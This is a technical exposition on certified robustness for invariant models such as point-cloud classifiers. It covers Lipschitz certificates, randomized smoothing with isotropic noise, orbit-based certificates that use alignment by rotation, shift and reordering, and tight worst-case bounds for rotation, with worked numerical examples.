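### Lipschitz bounds and the evidence up to 2026

A verifier can skip the layer-by-layer calculation if there is a known bound on how fast the network's scores can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. If the top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin m, the predicted class cannot change within a radius of m/(√2·L) around the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that this certificate requires only one run of the model. Networks built from standard layers other than attention have a finite L, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. A useful certificate needs an architecture with a known L and margins large enough for the radius to matter.

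For invariant models, the input distance should be the distance after alignment. Mathematicians have studied bi-Lipschitz invariants, which are features whose rate of change with respect to this distance is bounded above and below. The upper bound is enough for a certificate, and the lower bound keeps different shapes from becoming almost indistinguishable. Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, list point clouds and biological landmarks among the possible applications. For finite groups, *G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits* (2023) constructs such features by sorting, using at most twice as many dimensions as the input. It also proves that every Lipschitz invariant function can be computed from these features, so restricting a model to them excludes no such function. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) measures the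 quality of the features by their distortion, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound, which is at best 1.

Rotations form an infinite group, but they also have a good invariant. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner products between all pairs of points, which rotations and reflections leave unchanged. *Bi-Lipschitz Quotient embedding for Euclidean Group actions on Data* (2024) proves that the distance between the matrix square roots of XXᵀ and X′X′ᵀ is between 1 and √2 times the distance between the clouds after the best rotation or reflection aligns them. Pairwise distances between points have no such lower bound, as the flat hexagon in the previous section showed.

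These results are enough to design a white-box certificate. If a 1-Lipschitz network takes the square root of XXᵀ as its input, the whole model has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so a margin of 0.4 gives a certified radius of 0.2 for clouds in every orientation. But the model could not distinguish mirror images, and a cloud of 1,024 points would produce a matrix with more than a million entries. The network would also have to be invariant to reordering. Sverdlov and colleagues believe their 2025 paper is the first to seek bi-Lipschitz features for reordering, rotation and shift together. Their construction for three or more dimensions needs additional assumptions, and in their experiments they match points between clouds rather than certify predictions.

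Schuchardt and Günnemann wrote in 2022 that no white-box certificates existed for rotation-invariant models. In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues wrote that there was no earlier work on proving robustness for rotation-equivariant models. As of October 2026, there still seems to be no published white-box certificate for a network that is invariant to rotation by every angle, although nothing rules one out in principle. Networks that are invariant only to quarter turns are easier to certify, because they can be built from convolutions that use four rotated copies of each filter, and existing verifiers can bound convolutions.

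Recent work on related models has used noise or voting instead. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses noise to certify a rotation-equivariant network that predicts the angle of a handwritten digit. Its best method gave an average certified radius 1.76 times that of an earlier smoothing method. For point clouds, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) derives a certificate from a majority vote over parts of each cloud.

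### Which noise preserves invariance

Randomized smoothing applies to all the designs above, because it uses only their predictions on noisy inputs. On one graphics processor, Schuchardt and Günnemann's rotation-invariant PointNet took an average of 1.6 seconds to process 11,000 noisy copies of a ModelNet40 object, and the invariant DGCNN took 25 seconds. The jumps in alignment and neighbour graphs don't invalidate the certificate, because the formula for the radius holds even if the base classifier g is discontinuous.

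However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier f, which can inherit the invariance of g only if the noise has the right symmetry. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same standard deviation in every direction, is sufficient. If g is invariant under a group of rotations, reflections, shifts or any combination of these, then so is f. The same holds for reordering.

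To see why, let p_y(X) be the probability that g assigns class y to a noisy copy of X. The density of isotropic Gaussian noise depends only on the distance ‖Z − X‖ between the noisy copy Z and the original, so we can write it as q(‖Z − X‖). Let **1**[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For any transformation τ in the group,

p_y(τX) = ∫ **1**[g(Z) = y] q(‖Z − τX‖) dZ.

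Now substitute Z = τW. Rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings do not change volume, so dZ becomes dW:

p_y(τX) = ∫ **1**[g(τW) = y] q(‖τW − τX‖) dW.

These transformations also preserve distances, so ‖τW − τX‖ = ‖W − X‖. The invariance of g gives g(τW) = g(W), and therefore

p_y(τX) = ∫ **1**[g(W) = y] q(‖W − X‖) dW = p_y(X).

Every class has the same probability before and after the transformation, so the most likely class is also the same. The proof works for any noise whose density depends only on distance, although the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p) is specific to Gaussian noise.

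Noise that is stronger along one axis can break the invariance. For example, a base classifier might call two atoms in the plane "bonded" if they are between 0.95 and 1.05 Å apart and "separate" otherwise. It depends only on the distance, so it is invariant to every rotation. Suppose the atoms are 1 Å apart and we add independent Gaussian noise to both, with a standard deviation of 0.1 Å horizontally and 0.01 Å vertically.

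If the atoms lie side by side, the strong noise acts along the line between them and directly changes their distance. The base classifier then predicts "bonded" with a probability of only 0.28, so the smoothed classifier predicts "separate". If we turn the pair by 90°, the strong noise acts across that line, and a sideways movement of 0.1 Å lengthens the distance by only about 0.005 Å. The probability of "bonded" rises to 0.97, so the smoothed prediction changes even though the base classifier gives the same prediction for both orientations.

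Someone might choose such noise if their sensor measures depth less precisely than direction. The following table shows which invariances smoothing is guaranteed to preserve for different types of noise.

| Noise | Rotation | Shift | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal on all coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian, stronger along one axis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian, stronger for certain row numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
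| Uniform and independent on each coordinate | No | Yes | Yes |

Uniform noise is not compatible with rotation, even though its standard deviation is the same along every axis, because it fills a cube and rotating a cube moves its corners. Noise that varies between atoms can remain compatible with reordering if its strength depends on the chemical element instead of the row number. Vector predictions, such as forces, need further conditions, which Schuchardt and colleagues provide.

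Even isotropic noise does not preserve invariance to scaling, because scaling changes distances. For a scale-invariant base classifier, doubling the size of a cloud has the same effect as halving the standard deviation of the noise, so the smoothed classifier's predictions can depend on size. Rescaling every cloud to a standard size before adding the noise avoids this, but the certified radius then refers to the rescaled coordinates.

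The theorem also holds if g is not invariant on some inputs, as long as the noise produces those inputs with probability zero. For example, PCA has no unique axes when two eigenvalues are equal, so a PCA-based classifier may not be invariant for such clouds. Gaussian noise produces an exact tie with probability zero, so these clouds do not affect the integral. Exceptions with positive probability can change p_y, so approximate invariance from data augmentation is not enough.

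The invariance of f holds for exact probabilities, but a computer estimates these from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. If two classes are almost equally likely, runs on X and on a rotated copy of X may return different classes by chance. The certification procedure limits this risk by abstaining in such close cases.

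## How can a known invariance enlarge a guarantee?

Smoothing an invariant network with noise that is equally strong on every coordinate produces a classifier whose prediction provably stays the same within a radius r of an input X. The prediction for any input also provably stays the same when a transformation from the network's symmetry group is applied to that input. Schuchardt and Günnemann combine these properties in the orbit-based certificate, which extends a guarantee about small displacements to small displacements followed by any rotation, shift or reordering, and needs no additional noisy samples.

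### From a ball to the orbits through it

Let B be the certified region around X, and let y be the prediction f(X). The argument has three steps:

1. The certificate gives f(Z) = y for every Z in B.
2. The invariance gives f(τZ) = f(Z) for every Z and every transformation τ in the group.
3. Therefore f(τZ) = y for every Z in B and every τ.

The inputs τZ form the enlarged region, which is the union of all orbits that pass through B. An altered input X′ lies in this region if some transformation moves it into B. If X′ = τZ, the inverse of τ does this. When B is a ball of radius r, the condition is

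min over τ in the group of ‖τX′ − X‖ < r.

The left-hand side is the action-induced distance. The radius has not changed, but it now limits the distance that remains after alignment.

We can draw the enlarged region when the input has only two coordinates. If the input is two points on a line, it corresponds to a single point in a plane, and B is a disc. Shifting both points by the same amount moves the input parallel to the plane's diagonal, so the orbits through the disc fill an infinite strip of width 2r. Within the strip, the pair can be anywhere on the line, but the gap between the two points can change by less than √2·r, which is 0.33 for r = 0.233. If the input is instead one point in the plane and the symmetry is rotation about the origin, the orbits through the disc fill a ring. The ring contains every point whose distance from the origin differs from the original distance by less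 than r. For an original distance of 1 and r = 0.233, its area is about 17 times that of the disc.

With randomized smoothing, step 1 holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Step 2 involves no sampling, so the enlarged guarantee holds with the same probability for all transformed copies at once.

The three steps do not depend on B's shape or on how we obtained it. For example, 3DCertify can prove that PointNet's prediction stays the same if each coordinate of a cloud changes by up to 0.01. PointNet is exactly invariant to reordering the points, so the proof also covers every reordering of these perturbed clouds. It does not extend to rotations, because PointNet is not invariant to rotation.

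Schuchardt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to 3DVerifier. They cite an average certified distance of 0.959 for PointNet and conclude that it also holds after the best reordering. The inference is sound, but 0.959 is about as large as the distances 3DVerifier reports for networks with a T-Net, and those distances are hard to interpret. Any doubt about the original certified distance also applies to the enlarged region.

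### Checking a particular input

To decide whether the guarantee covers X′, we have to find the transformation that brings X′ closest to X. Schuchardt and Günnemann list the solution for each group. Below, Δ = X′ − X is the displacement matrix and m is the mean displacement of the N points.

| Invariance of the model | Distance to compare with r | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | ‖Δ − **1**mᵀ‖ | Subtract the mean displacement |
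| Rotation | min over R of ‖X′Rᵀ − X‖ | Singular value decomposition |
| Rotation and shift | The same, with both clouds centred | Centre, then decompose |
| Reordering | min over P of ‖PX′ − X‖ | Assignment problem |
| All three | min over P, R and t of ‖P(X′Rᵀ + **1**tᵀ) − X‖ | No efficient exact method known |

For shifts, the squared raw distance splits into two parts:

‖Δ‖² = N‖m‖² + ‖Δ − **1**mᵀ‖².

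Shift invariance removes the first part of the distance, which comes from the movement that all points share. In a cloud of 1,024 points, shifting every point by 0.01 contributes 0.32 to the raw distance, which is as large as the largest radius available with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples. The gain is small when only one atom moves, because there is little shared movement to remove. In a 20-atom molecule with r = 0.233 Å, shift invariance increases the distance a single atom may move by only 0.006 Å, to 0.239 Å.

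For rotations, expanding the square gives

‖X′Rᵀ − X‖² = ‖X′‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(R X′ᵀX),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation is the one that makes this trace as large as possible. This is a version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Wolfgang Kabsch published a solution for crystallographers in 1976. The singular value decomposition writes X′ᵀX as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and S is diagonal with non-negative entries. The best orthogonal matrix is VUᵀ. If its determinant is −1, it includes a reflection, and reversing the sign of the direction with the smallest singular value turns it into the best pure rotation. For a model that is also invariant to reflections, VUᵀ is already the answer. The matrix X′ᵀX has only three rows and three columns for points in space, however many points there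 are, so this step is fast.

For reordering, we calculate the squared distance between every altered point and every original point. We then pair the points one to one to minimize the total squared distance between paired points. The Hungarian algorithm solves this assignment problem exactly in polynomial time.

### An example with two points

Suppose X consists of the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the altered input X′ consists of (0.1, 1) and (0, −1). X′ is X after a quarter turn, with an error of 0.1 in the position of the first point. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.233.

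| Transformations used to align X′ with X | Remaining distance | Below 0.233? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.952 | No |
| Reordering | 1.952 | No |
| Shift | 1.951 | No |
| Rotation | 0.071 | Yes |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0018 | Yes |

The displacements are (−0.9, 1) and (1, −1). Their squared entries sum to 3.81, so the raw distance is √3.81 ≈ 1.952. Swapping the two points would increase the sum to 4.21, so the original order gives the smaller distance. The mean displacement is (0.05, 0), and subtracting it barely changes the distance.

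For rotation, the first column of X′ᵀX contains 0.1 and 2, and the second contains zeros, so its only non-zero singular value is √4.01 ≈ 2.0025. The squared norms of the clouds are 2.01 and 2, so the remaining squared distance is 4.01 − 2 · 2.0025 ≈ 0.005, which gives a distance of 0.071. The best rotation is 87.1° clockwise rather than 90° because it also compensates for part of the error.

Centring the altered pair moves its points to (0.05, 1) and (−0.05, −1). They lie in opposite directions from the centre, so a rotation can line both up with the original points. Each is 1.00125 from the centre instead of 1, so the total distance between the two pairs after the rotation is 0.0018. A model that ignores position and orientation can only use the distance between the two points in a pair, which the error changed from 2 to just 2.0025.

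Each row of the table applies only to models with the corresponding invariance. If a model is invariant only to shifts, its certificate does not cover this input, although the prediction may still be the same.

### Rotation and reordering together

The check becomes difficult when the model is invariant to both rotation and reordering, because the best choice of each depends on the other. A natural approach is to alternate between finding the best rotation with the singular value decomposition and the best ordering with the Hungarian algorithm. No step can increase the distance, but the procedure can stop before reaching the minimum.

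For example, take three points on a horizontal line, at −2, 0 and 2.4. A half turn moves them to 2, 0 and −2.4. Suppose a file lists this rotated copy from left to right, as −2.4, 0 and 2. After centring, the best correspondence without rotation pairs the points from left to right, and the best rotation for that correspondence is no rotation. The alternation stops there, at a distance of 0.33, which is above our radius of 0.233, even though a half turn and a reversal of the list would reduce the distance to zero. Starting the search from several angles makes such failures less likely.

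An imperfect search is still safe to use, because any alignment it finds gives an upper bound on the true minimum distance. If the distance after this alignment is below r, X′ must lie in the certified region. If it is above r, the check is inconclusive. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore call a check based on approximate alignment sound but not optimal.

Small molecules can be checked exactly because atoms can only swap places with atoms of the same element. Methane's four hydrogen atoms have 24 possible orders, and benzene's six carbon and six hydrogen atoms have 720 · 720 = 518,400. A computer can find the best rotation for each of these orders, but 1,024 unlabelled points have far too many orders to try.

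The guarantee doesn't require any of these searches. Suppose a laboratory knows that its total measurement error, taken over all coordinates, is below r. The true structure then lies within the certified region of the measured one in any orientation and any order, and the three-step argument proves that the prediction is the same for both. A search is needed only to check whether the certificate covers an input of unknown origin. Ordinary certificates also require a check for such inputs, but it takes only a subtraction and a norm.

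### Outputs that change with the input

The argument so far concerns class labels, which should stay constant. Schuchardt and colleagues extended it in 2023 to outputs that should change with the input, such as the forces on a molecule's atoms. They call a prediction f(x) robust, with input budget ε and output tolerance δ, if

d_out(f(x), τ⁻¹f(τx′)) ≤ δ

for every x′ within the ordinary distance ε of x and every transformation τ in the task's group. Here d_out is a distance between outputs. The formula perturbs the input slightly, transforms it, runs the model, and then undoes the transformation on the output before comparing.

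The centre of the triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) shows why we have to undo the transformation before comparing outputs. Rotating the triangle by 90° moves its centre by 1.05. A direct comparison would count this as a large error, although the new centre is correct for the rotated triangle. After we rotate the new centre back, the difference is zero. If the three points also move by a total distance of up to 0.1, the remaining difference is at most 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058, so the centre is robust with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.058 for every orientation.

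The definition aligns the two outputs using the inverse of the particular transformation that acted on the input. If it used whichever transformation gave the best match, a model could predict forces of the right size in the wrong direction without penalty, because some rotation would always align them.

If the model has all the symmetries of the task, a prediction is robust in this sense if and only if it is robust in the ordinary sense, with the same ε and δ. The proof takes one line. Equivariance means that f(τx′) = τf(x′), so

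τ⁻¹f(τx′) = τ⁻¹τf(x′) = f(x′).

The transformation drops out of the comparison, leaving the ordinary condition d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ. For a classifier with δ = 0, this condition gives the orbit-based certificate again.

The equivalence holds in both directions, so it also applies to attacks. An attacker who can also rotate a molecule after perturbing it can do no more damage to an equivariant model than one who can only perturb it. Existing attacks on raw coordinates therefore remain valid tests of the stronger definition. On graphs, a certificate based on the number of changed edges is automatically also a certificate for the graph edit distance.

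The definition refers to the task's symmetries, but the proof uses the model's. Ordinary robustness therefore implies the stronger kind only if the model has every symmetry of the task. If the model has a symmetry that the task lacks, the guarantee extends to inputs that may need a different answer, such as a 6 rotated into a 9.

### Why approximate invariance is not enough

Step 2 of the argument requires the invariance to hold for every transformation. Suppose a network trained on rotated digits recognises a digit at every angle except in a 1° range. A test with 100 random rotations would miss that range about three times out of four. If we then assumed the network was invariant and enlarged a certificate from another angle, we would declare the prediction safe at the angles where it is wrong.

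Smoothing can remove very narrow exceptions because the noise also rotates the cloud slightly, but it rotates a large cloud very little. For a cloud with a norm of 10.67, the average for the MNIST clouds, noise with σ = 0.1 produces rotations with a standard deviation of only about 0.5°. If the network's answer depends only on the angle, about 65% of the noisy copies of a cloud at the centre of the 1° range stay inside that range, so the smoothed classifier also gives the wrong answer.

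Training on rotated data usually reduces such errors without eliminating them. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trains an ordinary vision network, VMamba-T, on images from 100 ImageNet classes, rotated by random angles of up to 180° in either direction. Its accuracy still ranges from 85.0% to 86.5% across the four quarter turns, so at least 1.5% of the test images must get different predictions in different orientations. The training also lowers accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.5%. In *GC-LIF* (2026), training with rotations recovers much, but not all, of the accuracy that ordinary networks lose on rotated images.

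In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) fitted polynomials to a rotation-invariant energy function for three particles on a circle or a sphere. They measured how far each fitted function was from its own average over all rotations. With random rotations of the training examples, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of rotations, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. They reached exact invariance with a quadrature rule, a specially chosen set of rotations that reproduces the average over all rotations. Their proof of exactness applies to polynomial models, and ordinary neural networks are not polynomials.

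*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, augmentation combined with an added training penalty makes the set of equivariant networks an attractor, meaning that training pulls nearby networks towards it. A finite training run may come close to this set without reaching it. The paper notes that a network with built-in equivariance is exactly equivariant throughout training.

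Many applications don't need exact symmetry. Klintebäck and colleagues show that a slightly asymmetric energy model can still locate a molecule's stable shape accurately, whereas in long simulations even a small asymmetry can make the angular momentum drift. A certificate could also tolerate a small asymmetry if we had a proven limit on it. Suppose no rotation can change the smoothed classifier's probability for any class by more than η, whatever the input. The guarantee then holds after alignment within the smaller radius

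σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(½ + η)).

With σ = 0.1, p = 0.99 and η = 0.05, the radius falls from 0.233 to 0.220. But η must be a proven limit over all inputs and rotations, which an average error on test data does not provide. Schuchardt and colleagues leave certificates for "almost equivariant" models to future work.

Without such a limit, we can certify many rotated copies separately and check that their balls leave no gaps. For a flat cloud of norm 10.67 and a radius of 0.233 at every angle, neighbouring copies can be at most 2.5° apart, so a full turn takes about 145 certificates. Each certificate uses its own noisy samples and adds a chance of error. To allow for an additional perturbation of up to 0.2, the balls must overlap more, so neighbouring copies can be at most about 1.3° apart and the number of certificates roughly doubles to 285. In three dimensions, covering all rotations of a typical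 ModelNet40 object would take millions of certificates, while a network with exact invariance needs only one.

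## Is the enlarged guarantee the best one possible?

The radius of the orbit-based certificate depends only on p, the probability of the top class on noisy copies of the input X. The model's invariance then extends the guarantee to transformed copies of the inputs within that radius. Schuchardt and Günnemann also derived certificates that use p and the invariance together. For shifts, this gives the orbit-based certificate again, so it cannot be improved without further information. For rotations, this gives a strictly stronger guarantee, but it no longer takes the form of a single radius.

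### The most easily fooled invariant classifier

Let y be the predicted class at X, and let X′ be an altered input. Consider all classifiers h that meet two conditions:

1. On noisy copies of X, h returns y with a probability of at least p.
2. h(τZ) = h(Z) for every input Z and every transformation τ in the group.

The base classifier g is one of the invariant classifiers that return y with the same probability p on noisy copies of X. A tight certificate finds the smallest probability with which any of these classifiers returns y on noisy copies of X′. If this minimum is above one half, the smoothed prediction at X′ must also be y. If it is below one half, some invariant classifier with the same p has a different smoothed prediction at X′, so no certificate that relies only on p and the invariance can cover X′.

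Ordinary randomized smoothing imposes only the first condition. For a given perturbation, its bound depends only on p, which is why *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls it model-agnostic. The second condition removes classifiers from the search, so it cannot lower the minimum and may raise it. Researchers have also derived smoothing certificates from differential privacy and from Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, but Cullen and colleagues report that searching for the worst case has given the best results.

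A certificate is tight only with respect to the information it uses. For example, *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) proves that a certificate for many predictions on one graph is tight if we know only the smoothed outputs and which part of the graph can influence each prediction. Someone who knew more about the network might prove a stronger guarantee. Similarly, a particular rotation-invariant network may be much more robust than the tight certificate for rotation can guarantee.

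### One point in the plane

The effect of the second condition is easiest to see with a single point in the plane and rotation about the origin. Suppose X lies at the origin, σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99. Without invariance, the worst-case classifier has a straight boundary 0.233 from X. If the point moves 0.25 towards that boundary, the probability of y falls to 0.43 and the guarantee fails.

The output of a rotation-invariant classifier can depend only on the distance from the origin here, so its boundary cannot be straight. The worst such classifier returns y inside a disc around the origin and another class outside it. For the disc to contain 99% of the noisy copies of X, its radius must be 0.303. If X moves by 0.25 in any direction, 64% of its noisy copies still fall inside the disc. This share drops to 50% only when X has moved by 0.286.

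In this example, rotating X′ about the origin doesn't bring it closer to X, so the orbit-based certified radius stays at 0.233 instead of growing to 0.286. If X were at a distance of 1 from the origin, the worst-case boundary would be a much larger circle, almost straight on the scale of the noise. The two certificates would then differ by less than 0.001 for movements towards or away from the origin.

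### One representative for each orbit

For a cloud of many points, the search over functions h has infinitely many constraints, because h must be constant on every orbit. Schuchardt and Günnemann remove these constraints with a canonical map γ, which sends every input to one fixed representative of its orbit. So γ(Z) must lie in the orbit of Z, and γ(τZ) must equal γ(Z) for every τ. Their proof uses the following representatives.

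| Invariance | Representative | Free coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in D dimensions | First point at the origin | D(N − 1) |
| Rotation in the plane | First point on the positive x-axis | 2N − 1 |
| Rotation in space | First point on the positive x-axis, second in the xy-plane with y ≥ 0 | 3N − 3 |
| Rotation and shift in space | First point at the origin, next two placed by the rule for rotation | 3N − 6 |

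A few clouds have no unique position under these rules, such as those whose first point already lies at the centre of rotation, but the noise produces them with probability zero. The representative can also jump when a point moves slightly, which makes exact alignment hard for white-box verifiers. The jumps don't matter here because the map is used only in the proof, and no network has to run on its output.

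The derivation then takes three steps.

1. An invariant classifier satisfies h(Z) = h(γ(Z)), so its values on the representatives determine all its other values. We can choose those values freely, because no two representatives share an orbit. The invariance constraint has disappeared.
2. The random input is now γ(Z) instead of Z. To find its probability density, we describe each cloud by its representative and the transformation that leads from the representative to the cloud, and integrate over the transformations.
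3. The remaining problem has the same form as in ordinary smoothing, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma solves it. The worst-case classifier returns y for the representatives that are least likely under the noise around X′ relative to the noise around X, and includes just enough of them to reach probability p.

The second step resembles the change to polar coordinates, where dx dy becomes r dr dω. For rotation in the plane, the extra factor r is the first point's distance from the origin. This factor depends only on the representative and is the same for the noise around X and around X′, so it cancels when we divide one density by the other. The choice of representatives therefore does not affect the result.

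### The worst-case classifier

After the factors cancel, the density of an orbit depends on X only through the average

G_X(Z) = ∫ exp(−‖τZ − X‖² / (2σ²)) dη(τ).

The worst-case invariant classifier returns y exactly when

G_X′(Z) / G_X(Z) ≤ κ.

Here Z is the noisy input to classify, and τ runs over all transformations in the group. The exponential is a Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 if τZ and X nearly coincide and close to 0 if they are many standard deviations apart. The Haar measure η weights the transformations evenly, which for rotations in the plane means averaging over all angles. κ is the threshold at which the classifier returns y on noisy copies of X with probability p. The tight bound is the probability that the same classifier returns y on noisy copies of X′.

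Without the invariance, the average would contain only one term, for the transformation that changes nothing. The logarithm of the ratio would then be a linear function of Z, which gives the familiar flat boundary. The invariant classifier instead compares how well Z matches X′ and X over all orientations or positions. Averaging over a group is also a common way to build invariant models, and kernels averaged this way appeared in the support vector machine literature in 2005. Schuchardt and Günnemann find it fascinating that such kernels arise here from an invariance constraint alone.

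The paper's own formula has the inner product of τZ and X in the exponent instead of the squared distance. For rotations the two versions are equivalent, because rotating Z doesn't change its norm. The integral in the paper's version is infinite for shifts, but the paper's proof for shifts uses the full Gaussian density, so the result below still holds.

### Shifts: no room for improvement

For shifts, we can find the minimum without evaluating the integral. Any cloud consists of its mean position and a centred cloud, and a shift changes only the mean. A shift-invariant classifier therefore depends only on the centred cloud. Gaussian noise with equal strength on every coordinate affects the two parts independently, and the noise on the centred cloud is equally strong in every remaining direction.

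This leaves an ordinary smoothing problem with D(N − 1) dimensions instead of DN. If Δ = X′ − X is the displacement and m its mean over the points, the centred cloud moves by Δ − **1**mᵀ. The smallest possible probability of y at X′ is therefore

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ − **1**mᵀ‖/σ).

It exceeds one half exactly when ‖Δ − **1**mᵀ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The orbit-based certificate for shifts has the same condition, so that certificate is tight.

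Schuchardt and Günnemann reach the same formula by subtracting the first point from all the others. The differences all contain the first point's noise, so their errors are correlated. Accounting for this correlation has the same effect as subtracting the mean instead of the first point.

For two points on a line, with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the orbit-based certificate allows the gap between them to grow by less than 0.329. One shift-invariant classifier returns y whenever the gap is at most 0.329 larger than in X. The noise changes the gap with a standard deviation of √2 · 0.1 = 0.141, so this classifier returns y on 99% of the noisy copies of X, which matches the observed p. If the gap grows by exactly 0.329, half the noisy copies exceed the threshold, and any further growth changes the smoothed prediction. No valid certificate could therefore allow the gap to grow more.

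In this case, the most easily fooled of all classifiers already has the required symmetry. After alignment, the displacement has no component that all points share, so shifting a cloud moves it parallel to the classifier's flat boundary and cannot change its predicted class.

### Rotations: a strictly better bound

Rotations differ because they carry inputs across any flat boundary. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that if p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and X′ is not itself a rotated copy of X, then for every rotation R

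smallest probability of y at X′ > Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖X′Rᵀ − X‖/σ).

When R is the best rotation, the right-hand side is the bound that the orbit-based certificate uses. The inequality is strict, so this certificate is not tight for rotation.

The proof relies on a later addition to the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The original lemma shows that a classifier with a flat boundary is a worst case among all classifiers. In 1951, George Dantzig and Abraham Wald showed that every worst case must have this form, except on a set of probability zero. It is then enough to show that no classifier with a flat boundary is rotation-invariant.

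In the plane, a half turn sends Z to −Z. If Z lies far enough from the boundary, −Z lies on the other side, where the classifier gives a different answer. In three dimensions, replacing Z by −Z is a reflection, so the proof uses a half turn about one axis, which reverses the signs of the other two coordinates. The worst-case classifiers are therefore not rotation-invariant, so even the most easily fooled rotation-invariant classifier is more robust than they are.

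If X′ is an exact rotated copy of X, the two bounds are equal. A rotation-invariant classifier cannot distinguish the noisy copies of X′ from those of X, so the probability of y is still p.

The inequality also enlarges the certified region. At the edge of the orbit-based region, the right-hand side is exactly one half but the tight bound is still above it, so the guarantee extends at least slightly further. How much further depends on the size of the cloud relative to the noise, as it did for the single point.

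### The formula in two dimensions

In the plane, we can work out the average over all rotations. Let ⟨Z, X⟩ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and let X⊥ be X turned clockwise by 90°. For a rotation by the angle ω,

⟨ZRᵀ, X⟩ = ⟨Z, X⟩ cos ω + ⟨Z, X⊥⟩ sin ω.

This is a cosine wave with the height

s_X(Z) = √(⟨Z, X⟩² + ⟨Z, X⊥⟩²).

The height s_X(Z) is the largest inner product that any rotation of Z can have with X, so it measures how well the two clouds match after the best rotation. Averaging the exponential of a cosine wave over a full turn gives I₀, the modified Bessel function of order zero:

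I₀(z) = (1/π) ∫ exp(z cos α) dα, with α running from 0 to π.

It equals 1 at z = 0 and grows almost exponentially for large z. The worst-case classifier returns y when

I₀(s_X′(Z)/σ²) / I₀(s_X(Z)/σ²) ≤ κ.

For the single point at the origin, s_X(Z) is zero and s_X′(Z) is proportional to Z's distance from the origin. The ratio therefore grows with that distance, which gives the disc.

However many points the cloud has, this rule uses only four numbers computed from Z: its inner products with X′, X′⊥, X and X⊥. They are jointly normal because each is a linear function of Gaussian noise. Their means and correlations follow from four parameters, which describe the input and its displacement in units set by σ:

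- ‖X‖, the size of the original cloud
- ‖Δ‖, the size of the displacement
- ε₁ = ⟨X, Δ⟩, which measures how far the displacement stretches or shrinks the cloud
- ε₂ = ⟨X⊥, Δ⟩, which measures how far the displacement turns it

In the previous section's example, X consists of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and X′ of (0.1, 1) and (0, −1). The parameters are ‖X‖² = 2, ‖Δ‖² = 3.81, ε₁ = −1.9 and ε₂ = −2. The four inner products have the following means.

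| Centre of the noise | ⟨Z, X′⟩ | ⟨Z, X′⊥⟩ | ⟨Z, X⟩ | ⟨Z, X⊥⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X′ | 2.01 | 0 | 0.1 | −2 |

The rows look very different, but the classifier uses only the heights computed from each pair. At the centre of the noise around X, the heights are 2.0025 for the match with X′ and 2 for the match with X. At the centre of the noise around X′, they are 2.01 and 2.0025. With σ = 0.1, each inner product has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a rotation-invariant classifier can hardly distinguish the two inputs. For p = 0.99, the orbit-based bound guarantees a probability of 0.947 at X′, and by the theorem the tight bound is higher.

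One of the four parameters is redundant. Rotating X′ doesn't change the probabilities of any rotation-invariant classifier, so we can align X′ with X before computing the bound. This makes ε₂ zero. The other three parameters are the size of the cloud, the size of the remaining displacement, and the amount of stretching.

### Three dimensions, and rotation with shift

A rotation in space has three angles. Integrating over one of them again gives a Bessel function, but the remaining integral over the other two has no known closed form. Schuchardt and Günnemann compute that integral numerically with Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature, a weighted sum of the function's values on a fixed grid. They use degree 20 for each angle, which takes about 400 function values for each average. The classifier depends on Z only through the two 3 × 3 matrices XᵀZ and X′ᵀZ, so for a cloud of 1,024 points, each noisy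 copy requires 18 jointly normal numbers instead of 3,072 coordinates.

The numerical integration can be inaccurate when the noise is small compared with the size of the cloud. For a ModelNet40 cloud of average norm and σ = 0.1, nearly all of the average over rotations comes from those within about 1° of the best one. A grid of 20 angles around a full turn has an average spacing of 18°, so it can easily miss these rotations. The computed bounds for such clouds may therefore be inaccurate, and the stated confidence level does not account for this error. The formula for the plane avoids the problem because it needs no grid.

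If the model is invariant to both rotation and shift, we first centre X and X′ and then apply the certificate for rotation. This works for the same reason as the formula for shifts. The classifier's output depends only on the centred cloud, the noise on that cloud is equally strong in all remaining directions, and rotating a centred cloud leaves it centred.

### Evaluating the bound by sampling

For rotations, there is no closed formula for either the threshold κ or the final probability. Schuchardt and Günnemann estimate both by sampling, in the same way that ordinary smoothing estimates p. To keep the certificate valid, they make every estimate too low rather than too high:

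1. They run the network on noisy copies of X and compute a lower confidence bound on p.
2. They draw the four or 18 normal numbers for the noise around X, compute the ratio of averages for each draw, and sort the results. From the sorted list they choose a value that is very likely below the true κ.
3. They draw the normal numbers for the noise around X′, count how often the ratio is at most the chosen κ, and compute a lower confidence bound on that probability.

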